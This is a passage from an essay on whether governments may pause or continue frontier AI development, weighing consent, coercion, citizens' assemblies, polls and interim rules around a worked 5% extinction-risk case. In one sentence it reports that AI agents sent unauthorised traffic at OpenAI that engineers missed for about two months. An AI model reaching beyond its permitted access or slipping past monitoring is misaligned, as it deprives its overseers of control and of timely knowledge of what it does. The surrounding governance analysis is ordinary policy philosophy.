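*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, gives a reason to think this could work. It compares the AI race to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's stag hunt, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and goes after the hare only if he doubts that the others will stay. Landemore and Tang conclude that developers and governments need assurance about one another, not coercion. This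 is the same situation as the middle range in Roussel and colleagues' model, where a joint pause and a joint race are both stable.

The stag hunt comparison assumes that everyone prefers the stag. If one developer thinks the danger is imaginary, or that winning is worth the risk, no assurance will persuade it to sign, and a pledge that needs every signature will never take effect.

Companies have actually made a much weaker agreement. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers that each company should have: internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest. Trump called the accord morally binding,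 but it is not legally enforceable. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that the heads of Microsoft and AMD came to the White House meeting but did not sign.

The accord coerces nobody, so the no-coercion view permits it. But the companies promised only to check their systems, so they can keep building them. The public still has not accepted the remaining risk, which is the risk of Continuing minus whatever the controls prevent. The accord also suggests that the measures may later be worth turning into law. A company that signs to avoid a harsher law may not be free to refuse, but this is less of a worry here because Trump said companies should police themselves.

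### Asking the public

Landemore and Tang would involve the people at risk through a global citizens' assembly that reflected humanity's diversity and was independent of AI companies and governments. They think governments and developers need a witness they can all trust and inspectors who can see whether each is keeping to the agreed pace. Evaluators who are hired by the companies and apply the companies' own limits cannot reassure a rival.

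In August, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had proposed reaching such an assembly in three stages. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want the technology to do and what it must never do. This could produce draft principles within months. Next, people would discuss the draft with one another online. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could approve, change or replace the earlier results.

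Some evidence suggests that large-scale consultation is possible. Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries in a single week. But they were only 0.001% of the world's population, and all of them had chosen to use an AI product. Landemore accepts that the first stage would have limited legitimacy, partly because AI models tend to flatten moral differences when they summarise people's views.

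The final document would work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, with no court to enforce it. That would satisfy the no-coercion view, except for Landemore's suggestion that those who refuse to take part could lose favourable access to chips. But an unenforced document lowers the risk only if developers choose to follow it.

Opinion polls are quicker, and several from the autumn of 2026 suggest that Americans dislike the present pace of AI development. An Associated Press-NORC poll found that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

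Poll answers about what to do about AI vary with the question. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68% supported and 25% opposed the Sanders and Casar proposal to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently (Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*). The question combined the two measures, so some supporters may have wanted only one of them. In an October poll, over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). But in a mid-September CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, respondents wanted to slow AI development, and very few wanted to stop it completely (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*).

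None of these questions is about whether people would accept a stated risk of death. A person can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a ban, or fear for human survival and still want the cures. The polls also cover only Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population. Even so, the polls make it harder to defend Continuing by claiming that people would consent if asked.

### Why a majority cannot consent for everyone

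If two of the three passengers in Häggström's taxi told the driver to jump the gap, the third would still not have agreed. A vote binds an outvoted member only if she agreed to accept the result, or if something other than consent gives the group authority over her. People who join a club have usually agreed to accept its votes, but the world's population has never accepted a rule that lets a majority decide what risks everyone must bear.

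Suppose the whole world voted on the Sanders and Casar proposal and split as the American voters did. The 25% against it would be 2 billion people, probably including many AI developers. If a majority chose Continuing instead, everyone who voted for a pause would face a 5% risk of death that they had refused.

An agreed pause needs far fewer people's consent than Agreed Continuing. It needs the consent only of those who would have to stop, about 100,000 people in the worked case. A voter who dislikes the pause but does no AI work isn't being made to stop anything, so the pause doesn't need that voter's consent. Agreed Continuing needs the consent of all eight billion people who would bear the risk, and any of them could veto it. Getting 100,000 signatures from people who disagree about AI would be hard, but it is at least imaginable.

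Landemore points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions while excluding women, and that later generations corrected those constitutions without declaring them void. This is a good reason to start with an imperfect assembly. But the women governed by those constitutions had not consented to them, so any legitimacy the constitutions had came from something other than consent. A strict consent-based prohibition allows no other source of legitimacy.

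Hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to if asked, is no better as a substitute for actual consent. If you take a woman's bicycle without asking, correctly guessing that she would gladly have lent it to you may make the offence smaller, but she still has not lent it. And a guess about what eight billion people would agree to is sure to be wrong about some of them.

Some philosophers instead define hypothetical consent as what a reasonable and well-informed person would accept. A supporter of a pause can then say that any reasonable developer would stop, and Bostrom's defenders can say that any reasonable person would take a 5% risk for the chance of a much longer life. To decide between them, we have to work out which option is better for people, as we would under the welfare view, so consent no longer plays any part in the answer.

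Hansson's more demanding test requires a fair system of risk-taking that benefits each person. A developer could come closer to passing it by sharing its profits widely and letting the people at risk help set the limits. But Continuing would still fail the test for anyone who bears the danger and dies of something else before the cures arrive. A pause could fail a similar test for an old man who would otherwise have lived to benefit from those cures.

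One could extend the test to coercion by asking whether a restriction belongs to a fair system that benefits the people it restricts. A pause in the worked case might pass, because it cuts each researcher's own risk of dying from 5% to 1%. Anyone who accepts both tests may therefore have a permitted option, but they get it by replacing two prohibitions based on consent with two based on fairness and benefit. A researcher who refuses to stop has still not agreed to the pause.

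### While people decide

Treaties, contracts and assemblies all take time. If a government lets frontier development continue while it consults the public, people bear a risk they have not yet accepted. If it forces developers to wait, it coerces them before they have agreed. The rule that applies in the meantime therefore needs its own justification, which a future agreement cannot provide.

The interim rule can also decide the final result. If development continues until every developer agrees to stop, one stubborn developer can keep it going forever. If development is paused until everyone at risk agrees to a restart, one frightened person can prevent the restart forever. Asking people to consent to the interim rule would not help, because that would also take time.

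A short period of Continuing may be permissible if the risk is small enough. If the 5% risk in the worked case built up evenly over five years, 90 days would add about 0.25%. A threshold of 0.1% would forbid that, while a threshold of 2% would allow about eight such periods. Twenty would bring the total to the full 5%, so a government that keeps extending the consultation has to count the total risk, not just the risk from each extension.

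The danger is unlikely to build up so evenly. Hubinger thinks present models carry little risk and later ones much more, which would put the risk over the next 90 days below the average. But developers may not notice when the risk rises. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. That delay of roughly two months is about as long as the shortest wait in Amodei's scheme.

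The best argument for an interim pause is that, unlike extinction, it can be reversed. This is a strong reason on the welfare view, but the no-coercion view rejects it. Some effects of a pause may also be permanent. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 15 million people die in 90 days, and lifting the pause would not bring back any whom superintelligence would have saved.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, suggests an assembly could set limits for officials before an emergency, when there is still time to deliberate. Officials could then act quickly within limits the public already knew. This shortens the wait only if somebody has convened the assembly beforehand. A majority of its members still cannot consent for everyone else.

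Developers could also sign a short standstill agreement while the longer negotiations went on. Unlike a compulsory wait, it would coerce nobody, and if the remaining risk was below the threshold, it would expose nobody to a forbidden risk. But the leader cannot bring it about by herself. Finke also sees a fixed time limit as a possible stopgap while governments work out better conditions.

### When a permitted option exists

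For someone who thinks a government breaks the ban on imposed risk when it merely lets developers carry on, a permitted option exists only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Every developer who could create a serious risk has freely agreed to stop or slow down.
2. The agreement forces nobody else, such as chip owners or researchers in other fields, to do anything they have not accepted.
3. The total risk to each person, from the interim period, the pause and any later restart, stays at or below the threshold, or that person has accepted it.

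The first condition could be looser if some developers were too far behind to be dangerous. Their work would not push the risk over the threshold, so nobody would have to stop them. This helps only while they stay behind, and cheaper training would bring more of them close to the frontier.

The second half of the third condition is almost useless in practice. Even if every adult on Earth accepted a 5% risk, young children could not. Parents may consent to a dangerous operation for a sick child, but it is much less clear that they may expose a healthy child to a risk of death in return for cures she might never need. Because children are among those exposed, the risk itself has to fall to the threshold. If the threshold is 0.1%, an agreement would have to cut the risk from frontier AI to one-fiftieth of its level under Continuing in the worked case, and keep it there after development resumed.
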